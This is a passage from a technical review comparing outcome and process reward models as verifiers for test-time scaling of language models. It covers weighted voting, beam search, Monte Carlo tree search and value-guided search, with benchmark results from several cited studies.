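*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared all four rules on multiple-choice questions, with 16 solutions per question from each of five generators. The product and the minimum were always within half a percentage point of each other. The mean was worse than the minimum for every generator, by up to 2.5 points. The choice between product and minimum therefore seems to matter little in practice, even though the two can rank individual solutions differently.

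A judge that compares solutions directly doesn't need to score them. Zhang and colleagues used language models to judge a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons to find a winner among N solutions. With QwQ-32B-Preview as the judge, the tournament averaged 67.6% in the best-of-8 test, compared with 65.3% for choosing the solution with the largest share of steps judged correct. But with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and a 72B generator, the tournament did worse than the step-based method (67.7% against 69.0%).

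### Weighted voting

Best-of-N ignores how often each answer occurs, and majority voting ignores how good the solutions look. Score-weighted voting uses both. It adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach each answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

total for an answer = sum of the scores of the solutions that give it

Suppose a generator writes six solutions to the algebra problem from the first section, whose answer is 14:

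| Answer | Solution scores | Votes | Highest score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.70, 0.60 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

Majority voting returns 7, best-of-N returns 12, and weighted voting returns 14. One overrated solution does less damage in weighted voting than in best-of-N, because it has to outweigh all the solutions that agree on another answer. However, weighted voting needs a program that can recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options, but the requirement rules out proofs and most written answers.

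Uesato and colleagues found that weighted voting lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scored solution, but Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement with their much stronger PRM.

### Little difference on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues compared an ORM and a PRM as verifiers on GSM8K, using a 70B generator and 96 solutions per problem. Majority voting gave the wrong final answer on 22.3% of problems. Weighted voting reduced this to 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM.

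Both verifiers also selected better reasoning than majority voting did. Among selected solutions with the right answer, annotators found a mistake in 11.4% of those chosen by majority voting, 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM. The ORM and PRM figures are too uncertain to show a real difference between the two. The PRM started from the trained ORM and then learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, whereas the ORM had learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems.

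The ORM seemed to have learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can help produce a result that people rate highly.

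A system can also use scores to decide when not to answer. Uesato and colleagues let their system skip the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest. With the PRM, this reduced the error rate on the problems it answered from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### A large advantage on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned a PRM and an ORM from GPT-4 and tested them on 500 held-out MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions per problem. The PRM's top-scored solution was correct on 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM beat both however many solutions were sampled, and its lead grew as that number increased.

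One example shows how a PRM can find a right answer that voting would miss. The problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the generator gets right in only 0.1% of attempts. At that rate, about two of the 1,860 solutions would be right, too few to win a vote, but the PRM gave its highest score to a correct one. The researchers picked this example because it shows the PRM at its best.

The PRM was more accurate than the ORM in all five difficulty groups. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM became slightly less accurate as N rose, because a larger sample contained more wrong solutions that it could mistakenly rank highest. The PRM did not become less accurate when choosing among the same solutions.

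The rule for combining step scores hardly mattered. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, and counted neutral steps either as correct or as incorrect:

| Neutral steps count as | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Incorrect | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by four problems out of 500.

This large comparison can't show how much the step labels contributed, because the PRM and the ORM were trained on different solutions. The great majority of PRM800K's solutions have wrong answers, which would have been a problem for training an ORM, so the researchers trained it on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem instead. That set is about ten times as large as PRM800K and has no solutions in common with it. Adding PRM800K's solutions to the random ones didn't improve the ORM.

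They therefore ran a second comparison with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less computation than GPT-4. Here every verifier learned from the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, and only the labels differed. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM acted as the annotator. It marked a step as wrong if it gave the negative label a probability above 20%. The experiment had three kinds of label:

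- **Step labels:** the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake.
- **Outcome labels from the large PRM:** "right" if it accepted every step, and otherwise "wrong".
- **Outcome labels from the final answer:** "right" if the answer matched the known one.

The PRM, which was trained on step labels, was clearly the best at choosing among 500 solutions, whatever the size of the training set. The ORM trained on outcome labels from the large PRM came second, and the ORM trained on final-answer checks came third. The final-answer ORM did worse than the other ORM because its training labels counted solutions with flawed reasoning as right if they reached the right answer. The PRM beat the better ORM because step labels also identify where the first mistake is.

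These results also suggest why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference. Lightman and colleagues' small verifiers also performed about equally well when step labels were few and outcome labels many, and the advantage of step labels appeared once there were enough of them. The step labels in the small experiment came from a single strong model applying one standard, so the results may not hold for labels from rollouts or a weak judge, which contain many more errors.

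Lightman and colleagues also tested the large verifiers on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen during pretraining. The verifiers chose among 100 solutions to each question. The paper's text reports 224 questions, but the counts in its table add up to 234.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
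| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam. The ORM beat majority voting overall only because of the AMC, a mathematics competition similar to its training problems, and it scored lower than voting on all three AP exams. The PRM generalized better to other subjects, although chemistry and physics questions with calculated answers are still fairly close to mathematics.

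### Little difference across fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues tested whether the advantage holds in subjects such as law, history and medicine. They trained four verifiers from the same base models: discriminative and generative versions of an ORM and a PRM. The generative ORM writes a check of the whole solution and ends with one verdict. The generative PRM gives a verdict on each step and stops at the first mistake.

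They first repeated the mathematics comparison, with PRM800K as training data and a 7B Qwen model as the generator. As Lightman and colleagues had found, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM. The smaller ORM, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse than even majority voting. The generative verifiers did better than both discriminative ones, with the generative ORM slightly ahead.

The main test used MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. The verifiers were trained on about 84,000 solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, with step labels from Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows best-of-16 accuracy with 14B verifiers.

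| Generator | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

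The two discriminative verifiers always scored within a point of each other, so the step labels added almost nothing. The generative ORM scored highest with every generator, by 2 to 5 points. The generative PRM was always well behind it, but beat both discriminative verifiers on solutions from Gemma and the larger Llama, so Lee and colleagues are too harsh in calling it uncompetitive.

They then applied the same verifiers to harder science questions, where the generative ORM did best, and to medical and legal exams. On the exams, both generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM matched or beat the generative PRM.

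These results are not evidence against checking the steps, because the generative ORM is prompted to verify the solution step by step and does so in its written check. But its training does not depend on step labels, and it can reach its own conclusion about the whole solution. This approach takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues averaged ten written checks per solution, which took about 0.057 seconds, roughly a hundred times as long as either discriminative verifier.

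### Do errors build up with length?

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why PRMs struggle with long solutions. If the solution score is a product, its logarithm is a sum with one term for each of the T steps:

log(solution score) = log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log s_T

Each term contains some error. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so the expected squared error of the total grows at least in proportion to T. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version, in which errors on nearby steps can partly cancel:

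expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of a step's error. The proof assumes that errors on steps more than k apart are uncorrelated, that the covariance between closer ones is at least −ρ, and that σ² is greater than 2kρ, so that the bound is positive. An ORM makes a single prediction, and its squared error has an upper limit that does not depend on T.

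Much of this conclusion follows from the assumptions. The ORM's limit stays constant because the proof assumes a fixed limit on the variance of its error at every length. But an ORM has more to check in a longer solution, so its error could well grow too. The proof also concerns the product, whereas the main experiments used the minimum, where errors don't add up in this way.

The minimum has a related weakness, because a single wrongly low step score gives the whole solution a low score. If a PRM wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it flags at least one step in 10% of flawless 5-step solutions and in 45% of flawless 30-step ones.

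The error in a solution's total log score grows with the number of steps, but this does not necessarily change which solution is chosen. Suppose the errors in the steps' log scores are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 steps, the standard deviation of the total is 0.5. A mistake with a PRM score of 0.05 lowers the total by 3.0, six times as much, so the flawed solution would still almost always lose. Length matters more when the PRM gives middling scores to both mistakes and sound steps.

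The measurements give the argument some support. Lee and colleagues sorted solutions into eight groups by length, from one or two steps up to 14 or more. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became much worse than the ORMs at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They also measured the correlation between the average solution length in each subject and each verifier's improvement over majority voting. It was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.40 for the generative ORM and 0.32 for the discriminative ORM. With only 14 subjects, just the −0.61 would be surprising as a chance result.

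### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

Poor step labels are another possible explanation. To test this, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, varying the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step. The discriminative PRM quickly got worse at judging GSM8K solutions, while the generative PRM was much less affected. Real labelling errors may do more or less harm than random flips, because a judge tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake.

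Better labels helped the discriminative PRM on MMLU-Pro. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the solutions and replaced about 60% of the step labels. Best-of-16 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the discriminative ORM. The gain is small, but it suggests that the tie between the two verifiers was partly due to the quality of the step labels.

Lee and colleagues attribute the generative PRM's weaker results to how its training examples were selected. They kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first mistake, and checks of long solutions failed this test more often because they had more steps to match. This left 28% of the solutions in the generative PRM's training set, compared with 51% for the generative ORM, whose checks had to match only one label. In engineering, where solutions tend to be long, the shares were 14%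 and 37%. The generative PRM therefore trained on much shorter solutions than those it was tested on, and it tended to do worse in the subjects where this difference was largest.

Loosening the filter raised the share of solutions kept to 46% and shrank the difference in length by about a third, but accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The missing long solutions may be part of the explanation, but this experiment gives little reason to think they are the main one.

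### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Most PRM training assumes that a solution can't recover from a mistake. Lee and colleagues tested this assumption on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, which they treat as self-corrected. Both kinds of PRM did poorly on them. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made the ORMs better and the PRMs worse, perhaps because a larger PRM learns the no-recovery assumption more thoroughly.

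To test whether the ORMs had simply memorised the answers, Lee and colleagues replaced all the steps before the last one with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores fell sharply, so they must have depended on the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues used the same 521 solutions to test whether PRMs could find the mistake, whereas Lee and colleagues gave a verifier credit for accepting the solution. The set includes both solutions that correct the mistake and solutions that reach the right answer by luck or through two mistakes that cancel out, and the ProcessBench labels don't distinguish them. Because every answer is right, a verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score in Lee and colleagues' test. The result therefore shows that PRMs reject many solutions with right answers, but not that those solutions should have been accepted.

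The proof about length does not cover these solutions either, because it assumes that a correct final step means every earlier step was correct. That assumption fails when a solution recovers from an earlier mistake.

### Why best-of-N favours judging the answer

Best-of-N also gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. Suppose every sampled solution to a problem contains a mistake, but two still end in the right answer. A perfect step-checker gives all the solutions low scores, with no sound basis for preferring those two. A verifier that ignores the reasoning but recognises the right answer picks one of the two and gets full credit. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N therefore overstates the quality of PRMs that tolerate bad reasoning, and that choosing PRMs by their best-of-N results encourages this tolerance.

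Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step received the lowest score. For four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the final step scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions. Since the final step usually states the answer, they conclude that these PRMs have shifted towards judging answers. The share was much lower for the PRMs they trained themselves.

This pattern is weaker evidence of a problem in a PRM trained on rollouts than in one meant to score correctness. A PRM trained on rollouts predicts the chance of success, which should fall to zero by the end of a wrong solution, so its lowest score should come at or near the final step.

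The size of the bias depends on how often solutions with right answers contain bad reasoning. The ProcessBench annotators found this fairly often on MATH problems, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500 for every model tested. In that paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each solution against a reference. The difference could come from better generators or a more lenient judge.

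Such mismatches were far more common when models in the same paper had to pick which of two responses people preferred. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right preference with a flawed explanation 26% of the time, and a 7B reward model did so 44% of the time. With only two options, a model can often be right by luck. Lucky guesses are less likely but still possible on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU-Pro, so some of the ORMs' success there may come from accepting them.

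### When step scores are worth having

Even in mathematics, a PRM adds less when the generator is good. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* compares its PRM with majority voting over 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. The PRM was 12.6 percentage points better with a weak Mistral generator, 4.6 better with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.8 better with Qwen2.5-7B. When right answers are common among the samples, voting usually selects them.

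A small PRM can also be too weak to judge a large generator's solutions. In a best-of-8 test with solutions written by a 72B model, the Qwen team's 7B PRM did slightly worse than majority voting (69.9% against 70.2%). The team's 72B PRM and 72B ORM both did slightly better than voting, with almost equal scores. The table gives their average scores on solutions from the 7B generator across several mathematics and science test sets.

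| Method | 8 solutions, seven test sets | 64 solutions, six test sets | 64 solutions, MATH-500 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 66.2% | 56.3% | 84.2% |
| 7B PRM | 67.6% | 56.1% | 87.8% |
| 72B PRM | 69.3% | 59.2% | 87.8% |
| 72B ORM | 68.9% | 60.5% | 82.0% |

The PRM clearly leads on MATH-500, but the ORM is ahead on the six-set average. The ORM's lead is entirely due to the 2024 AIME, which has just 30 problems and on which the ORM got four more right. Without the AIME, the PRM leads the average by 66.3% to 65.3%. The two verifiers also had different training data, so the table is weak evidence for either kind of label.

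The ORM had also learned something about individual steps. When Zhang and colleagues gave it one prefix at a time, it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, higher than several public PRMs.

Step and outcome labels can work better together than separately. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), adding outcome labels to a model trained on step labels raised best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.1% to 73.4%, averaged over six generators and five sample sizes from 8 to 128. The paper's own method of combining the labels reached 74.4%, slightly more than the Qwen team's PRM, which was trained on much more step-labelled data.

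Step scores are also more useful for finding flawed work than for picking one answer. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) used a PRM to identify questions that are difficult for a model, including ones it answers correctly through flawed reasoning. Comparing the step scores with thresholds gave an F1 (calculated from precision and recall) of 0.80. Using the same PRM to give one score per solution gave 0.68, although a model trained as an ORM might have scored higher than 0.68.

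In medicine, a verifier trained without step labels has done well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8B model to search medical texts while it writes its check. Their dataset included step labels, but they rewarded the model only for correct verdicts on whole solutions. Weighted voting over up to 32 solutions from a 7B generator gave a 23.5% relative improvement over the generator alone on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The verifier also matched earlier medical reward models with an eighth as many solutions. Searching for evidence probably accounts for much of this performance, so the result is weak evidence about which labels are better.

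A PRM is most likely to beat an ORM when it has been trained on many accurate step labels from similar problems and few of the sampled solutions reach the right answer. A PRM also suits tasks where the reasoning has to be sound, such as tutoring, and best-of-N results understate its value there. If only the final answer matters and the step labels would come from a weak judge, an ORM takes fewer resources to train and will probably do as well. Outside mathematics, the best-supported choice so far is a generative ORM, if there is enough compute to generate its written checks.

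## Guiding generation step by step

Best-of-N and voting use a PRM only after every solution is complete. If a solution goes wrong at its second step, the generator still writes all the later steps. A search that scores prefixes with a PRM can drop the flawed prefix early and use those tokens to extend a better one.

Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the generator gets each one right 80% of the time. A complete solution is then right with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and four complete solutions include a right one 37% of the time. Suppose instead that the generator writes four candidates for each step and a perfect scorer picks one. All four candidates for a step are wrong only 0.16% of the time, so the finished solution is right 98% of the time, for the same number of generated tokens. The coverage of independent samples no longer limits accuracy, because the search can build a solution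 that none of those samples would have contained.

But the scorer's mistakes also add up across steps. If it picks a right candidate 90% of the time at each step when there is one, the finished solution is right only 34% of the time, compared with 37% for a perfect verifier choosing among four complete solutions.

### Beam search

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, use this version of beam search, with N candidates per round and M continuations of each prefix it keeps:

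1. Sample N candidates for the first step.
2. Score each one with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Sample M next steps for each prefix kept, which gives N candidates again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are finished or 40 rounds have passed, then choose among the finished solutions.

Take N = 8 and M = 4, and return to the algebra problem from the first section. Suppose the search has kept two prefixes. Prefix A calls the numerator x and has reached 5x = 2(3x − 7). Prefix B calls the denominator y, so the numerator is 2y/5, and has reached y = 3(2y/5) − 7. The generator writes four next steps for each, and the PRM scores them (the scores are invented):

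| Candidate | Next step | Score | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | So 5x = 6x − 14. | 0.93 | Yes |
| A2 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | 0.08 | No |
| A3 | Expanding the bracket gives 5x = 6x − 14. | 0.92 | Yes |
| A4 | Dividing by 2 gives 5x/2 = 3x − 7. | 0.85 | No |
| B1 | So y = 6y/5 − 7. | 0.90 | No |
| B2 | Multiplying by 5 gives 5y = 6y − 35. | 0.88 | No |
| B3 | So y = 6y/15 − 7. | 0.12 | No |
| B4 | This is a linear equation in y. | 0.70 | No |

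The search has removed both mistakes, A2 and B3. It has also dropped all of prefix B, which was sound, and kept A1 and A3, which are the same step in different words. In the next round, the generator writes four continuations of each. Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *ETS* that ordinary beam search tends to collapse in this way to a few distinct solutions, which lowers its accuracy even when the beam is wide.

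Two variants keep more variety. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) splits the beam into separate searches. With one search for each prefix here, it would keep A1 and B1. REBASE gives every prefix a share of the next round's continuations, which is larger for a higher score R:

share of a prefix = e^(R/T) / (sum of e^(R/T) over all the prefixes)

At a temperature T of 0.2, the value Hooper and colleagues used, the descendants of B would get 43% of the continuations, and the two mistakes together would get less than 1%.

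### Lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search

Lookahead search differs from beam search only in how it scores candidates. The generator continues each candidate for up to k more steps, and the PRM's score at the end of that continuation becomes the candidate's score. This should make the scores more accurate, because a PRM can better predict whether a solution will succeed when more of it is written. With k = 0, lookahead search is the same as beam search.

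Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every prefix it has tried in a tree, so it can return to one that beam search would have discarded. It repeats four operations, together called a simulation:

1. Starting from the problem, follow the most promising step at each branch until reaching a prefix with room for a new step.
2. Add a new step there.
3. Estimate the new prefix's value, either by finishing the solution or by asking the PRM.
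4. Update the average value of every step on the path.

"Most promising" includes a bonus for steps that the search has rarely tried. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, give the usual formula:

priority of a step = average value + c × √(ln(visits to the prefix) / visits to the step)

Suppose the search has visited a prefix 20 times. From there it took step A 15 times, with an average value of 0.70, and step B 5 times, with an average of 0.55. With c = 0.5, A's priority is 0.92 and B's is 0.94, so the search tries B next despite its lower average.

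The table compares the compute needed for solutions of ten 50-token steps. Each verifier call scores one prefix or one finished solution.

| Method | Tokens generated | Verifier calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting, 8 solutions | 4,000 | 0 |
| Best-of-8 | 4,000 | 8 |
| Beam search, 8 candidates per round | 4,000 | 80 |
| Lookahead search, 8 candidates, k = 3 | Up to 16,000 | 80 |
| MCTS, 80 simulations, PRM scores each new step | 4,000 | 80 |
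| MCTS, 80 simulations, each one finishes the solution | About 22,000 | 80 |

The last row assumes that the new steps are spread evenly over the ten positions and that the PRM scores each finished solution. Lookahead search with k = 3 could consider only two candidates per round if it used as many tokens as best-of-8. Snell and colleagues count its compute the same way, as N × (k + 1) solutions.

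The extra verifier calls in beam search need not add much computation. If the PRM stores its computations for the prefix, each call processes only the new step, and the 80 calls process 4,000 tokens in total, the same number as best-of-8. If the PRM reprocesses the prefix on every call, the total is about 22,000.

Token counts also leave out memory use. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a KV cache. Prefixes can share the cache for the text they have in common but need separate storage after they split, so prefixes that split early take up more memory. Moving this stored data often limits generation speed. Hooper and colleagues timed beam search, DVTS and REBASE with a 34-billion-parameter generator and 256 candidates per round. The three methods used similar numbers of arithmetic operations and model calls, but REBASE was much slower because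 its more varied prefixes shared less of the cache.

Their own method, ETS, drops prefixes whose latest steps mean the same thing and favours prefixes with a shared beginning. On MATH-500 it was as accurate as REBASE (52.8% against 52.0%) and processed 1.4 times as many problems per unit of time. They compared it only with other tree searches, so the result doesn't show whether ETS would beat best-of-N or majority voting. They also left out MCTS, which is hard to run in parallel because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones.

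### Budget and difficulty

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared these searches with best-of-N on MATH-500, using Google's PaLM 2-S* as the generator. They first trained a PRM on PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily found solutions that the PRM overrated, perhaps because the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset differ from PaLM 2's. They therefore trained a PRM on rollouts from PaLM 2-S* instead, so its scores estimate the probability of success. Every method had a budget of up to 256 solutions, and they chose the final answer by weighted voting.

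With small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it was often less accurate. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, so the better scores did not make up for the extra tokens.

The averages hide large differences between problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them, and compared best-of-N with a beam search that sampled four continuations per prefix:

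| Difficulty group | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search got worse as its budget grew; best-of-N did not |
| 3 and 4 | Beam search was consistently better |
| 5 (hardest) | Neither method made much progress |

On easy problems, most sampled solutions are already correct, so search can improve little and has more chances to find a prefix that the PRM overrates. On harder problems, complete correct solutions are rare, and the generator needs guidance to reach one.

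This suggests choosing the search method separately for each problem. Snell and colleagues picked the best search setting for each difficulty group on half of the problems and tested it on the other half. With 16 solutions per problem, this nearly matched best-of-N with 64, so it needed as little as a quarter of the computation. When they estimated difficulty from the PRM's scores instead of the known answers, the approach worked about as well with small computation budgets but lost some of its benefit with larger ones.

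However, both estimates of difficulty used 2,048 sampled solutions per problem, 128 times the 16-solution budget, and the comparison does not count that compute. The fourfold saving therefore shows how much compute the method could save if estimating difficulty took very little. It does not establish that the whole procedure beats best-of-N at equal compute.

In the mathematics-to-code paper, Chen and colleagues report a different ranking. With large generation budgets, MCTS was the most accurate method, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N led at first and MCTS overtook it only with more time. They plot these results without giving the numbers, and their test problems include some from PRM800K, which also supplied training data for their PRMs. Still, one would expect a time limit to hurt MCTS, because it has to run its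 simulations in sequence.

### The generator and the PRM

Snell and colleagues used one generator and a PRM made for it. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied both, using generators with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and seven public PRMs. They compared best-of-N, beam search and DVTS on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

Whether search was worth using often depended on the PRM. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, search guided by the Skywork or Qwen PRMs improved steadily as the budget grew. Search guided by Math-Shepherd or the RLHFlow PRMs did poorly, sometimes worse than majority voting, and best-of-N usually worked better with those models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PRMs scoring text unlike their training data. A PRM that scores a generator's style inaccurately does limited damage if it is used once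 at the end, but in search it repeatedly selects the wrong prefixes.

Accuracy on MATH was higher with PRMs that were better at finding mistakes. ThinkPRM's written checks also guided beam search better than a discriminative PRM did, and Setlur and colleagues improved beam search results by adding progress to the score.

The best method also depended on the size of the generator. A problem counts as easy here if the generator solves it in more than half of its attempts, and hard if it solves it in less than a tenth.

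| Generator size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 7B | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7B to 32B | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

This agrees with the earlier finding that search helps most on problems where the generator struggles but sometimes succeeds. Liu and colleagues used fixed limits instead of five equal groups because equal groups are a poor measure of difficulty when the generator is strong. Qwen2.5-72B answers 76% of the MATH-500 problems correctly in more than four out of five attempts at each, so even its middle group is easy.

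For each generator, they then compared majority voting with the best PRM-based strategy they had found. The table shows some of the MATH-500 results.

| Generator | One solution | Majority voting | Best PRM strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
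| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The gains over voting are large, especially for small generators, but the two methods did not use equal compute. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% with a 72B PRM and 88.0% with a 7B PRM. Reading a token with the 72B PRM takes about ten times as much computation as writing one with the 7B generator. At the same nominal budget, one RLHFlow PRM also led the search to write nearly twice as many tokens as the other. For the PRM methods, the table reports the best of several strategies, which gives them an advantage over a single method chosen in advance.

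The title refers to a 1B Llama model that scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with a budget of 512, compared with 71.4% for a single solution from a 405B model. On AIME, which is harder, the small model scored 10.0% and the large one 23.3%. Better training helped more than search there. Qwen2.5-7B reached 36.7% using search with the 72B PRM, but DeepSeek's R1-Distill model of the same size, trained on a strong reasoning model's solutions, scored 63.3% with a single solution.

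Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, also found no method that was best everywhere. They tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters on four reasoning datasets.

### Steps in long reasoning

The solutions discussed so far have perhaps ten or twenty steps. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write thousands of tokens before they answer, so treating each line as a step would require hundreds of scores per solution, many for remarks that neither help nor hurt the solution.

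Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid defining a step. They cut solutions at random points and had the 1.5B R1-Distill model write one completion from each cut, which gave 2.5 million examples from about 45,000 problems. They then trained a value model of the same size to predict, at every token of a completion, whether it would end up right, wrong or unfinished, so the predicted probability of "right" estimates the chance of success after any token.

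The search works on blocks of 4,096 tokens. It samples two continuations from each prefix and keeps the better half of all the candidates. With larger budgets, it runs several of these searches in parallel, as in DVTS. It chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by the value model's scores.

The table shows average accuracy on 120 problems from four recent high-school competitions, using the 1.5B generator and a budget of 256 solutions. The paper's abstract gives the budget for the best result as 64. Majority voting scored 39.7%.

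| Scoring model | Weighted voting | Search, then weighted voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| 1.5B model trained on the same data to rank solutions | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Here search did beat both kinds of voting at close to equal compute. The value model runs only once per block and adds well under 1% to the computation, and the searched solutions were about 12% shorter than ordinary ones. Search accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the lead over majority voting, and the rest comes from weighting the votes. The older PRMs, which were trained on short solutions, added almost nothing.

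The method for choosing the final answer also matters. When Wang and colleagues took the top-scored solution instead of a weighted vote, search gave no clear benefit over ordinary best-of-N. They also ran the search with randomly chosen blocks, keeping the weighted vote at the end. This did worse than choosing blocks with the value model, so the model's choices during the search contribute too.

With larger generators, search still beat majority voting at the same budget, by 56.4% to 50.5% for the 7B model and 61.0% to 59.6% for the 14B. But on the 2025 AIME, voting did better than search with the 14B model (67.0% against 59.6%). The value model was trained only on completions from the 1.5B generator, which may explain why it helped the largest generator least.

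Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens, and 4,096 was best at all three budgets they tested. At that size, the search makes only two or three choices in a typical solution, since the searched solutions averaged about 11,000 tokens. Smaller blocks probably did worse because a reasoning model's chance of success changes little over a few dozen tokens, so the value model's errors are larger than the differences it has to detect.

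Scoring more often would take little extra compute with the method in *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), because its scorer is a very small network that uses numbers the generator has already computed for its own text. The search uses the scores to stop weak solutions early. The researchers trained one scorer per generator, on 5,000 solutions with right answers and 5,000 with wrong ones.

### How often to check

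Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, treat the frequency of checking as a quantity to optimise. Let g run from 0, for one check at the end, to 1, for a check after every step. With a total budget C, the number of solutions is

N = C / (cost of writing a solution + c₀ + c₁g)

where c₀ is the fixed cost of verification and c₁ the extra cost of checking every step. Suppose writing a solution costs 1, c₀ is 0.05 and c₁ is 0.45. A budget of 15 then pays for 14 solutions with one check each, or 10 with a check after every step. Frequent checks are worthwhile only if the better choices make up for the four missing solutions. The paper argues that they do when the budget is large or the problem hard.

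The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 and compared best-of-N, using an ORM, with beam search, using a PRM:

| Problems | Solutions | Best-of-N | Beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 4 | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy | 32 | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard | 4 | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Hard | 32 | 55.4% | 63.1% |

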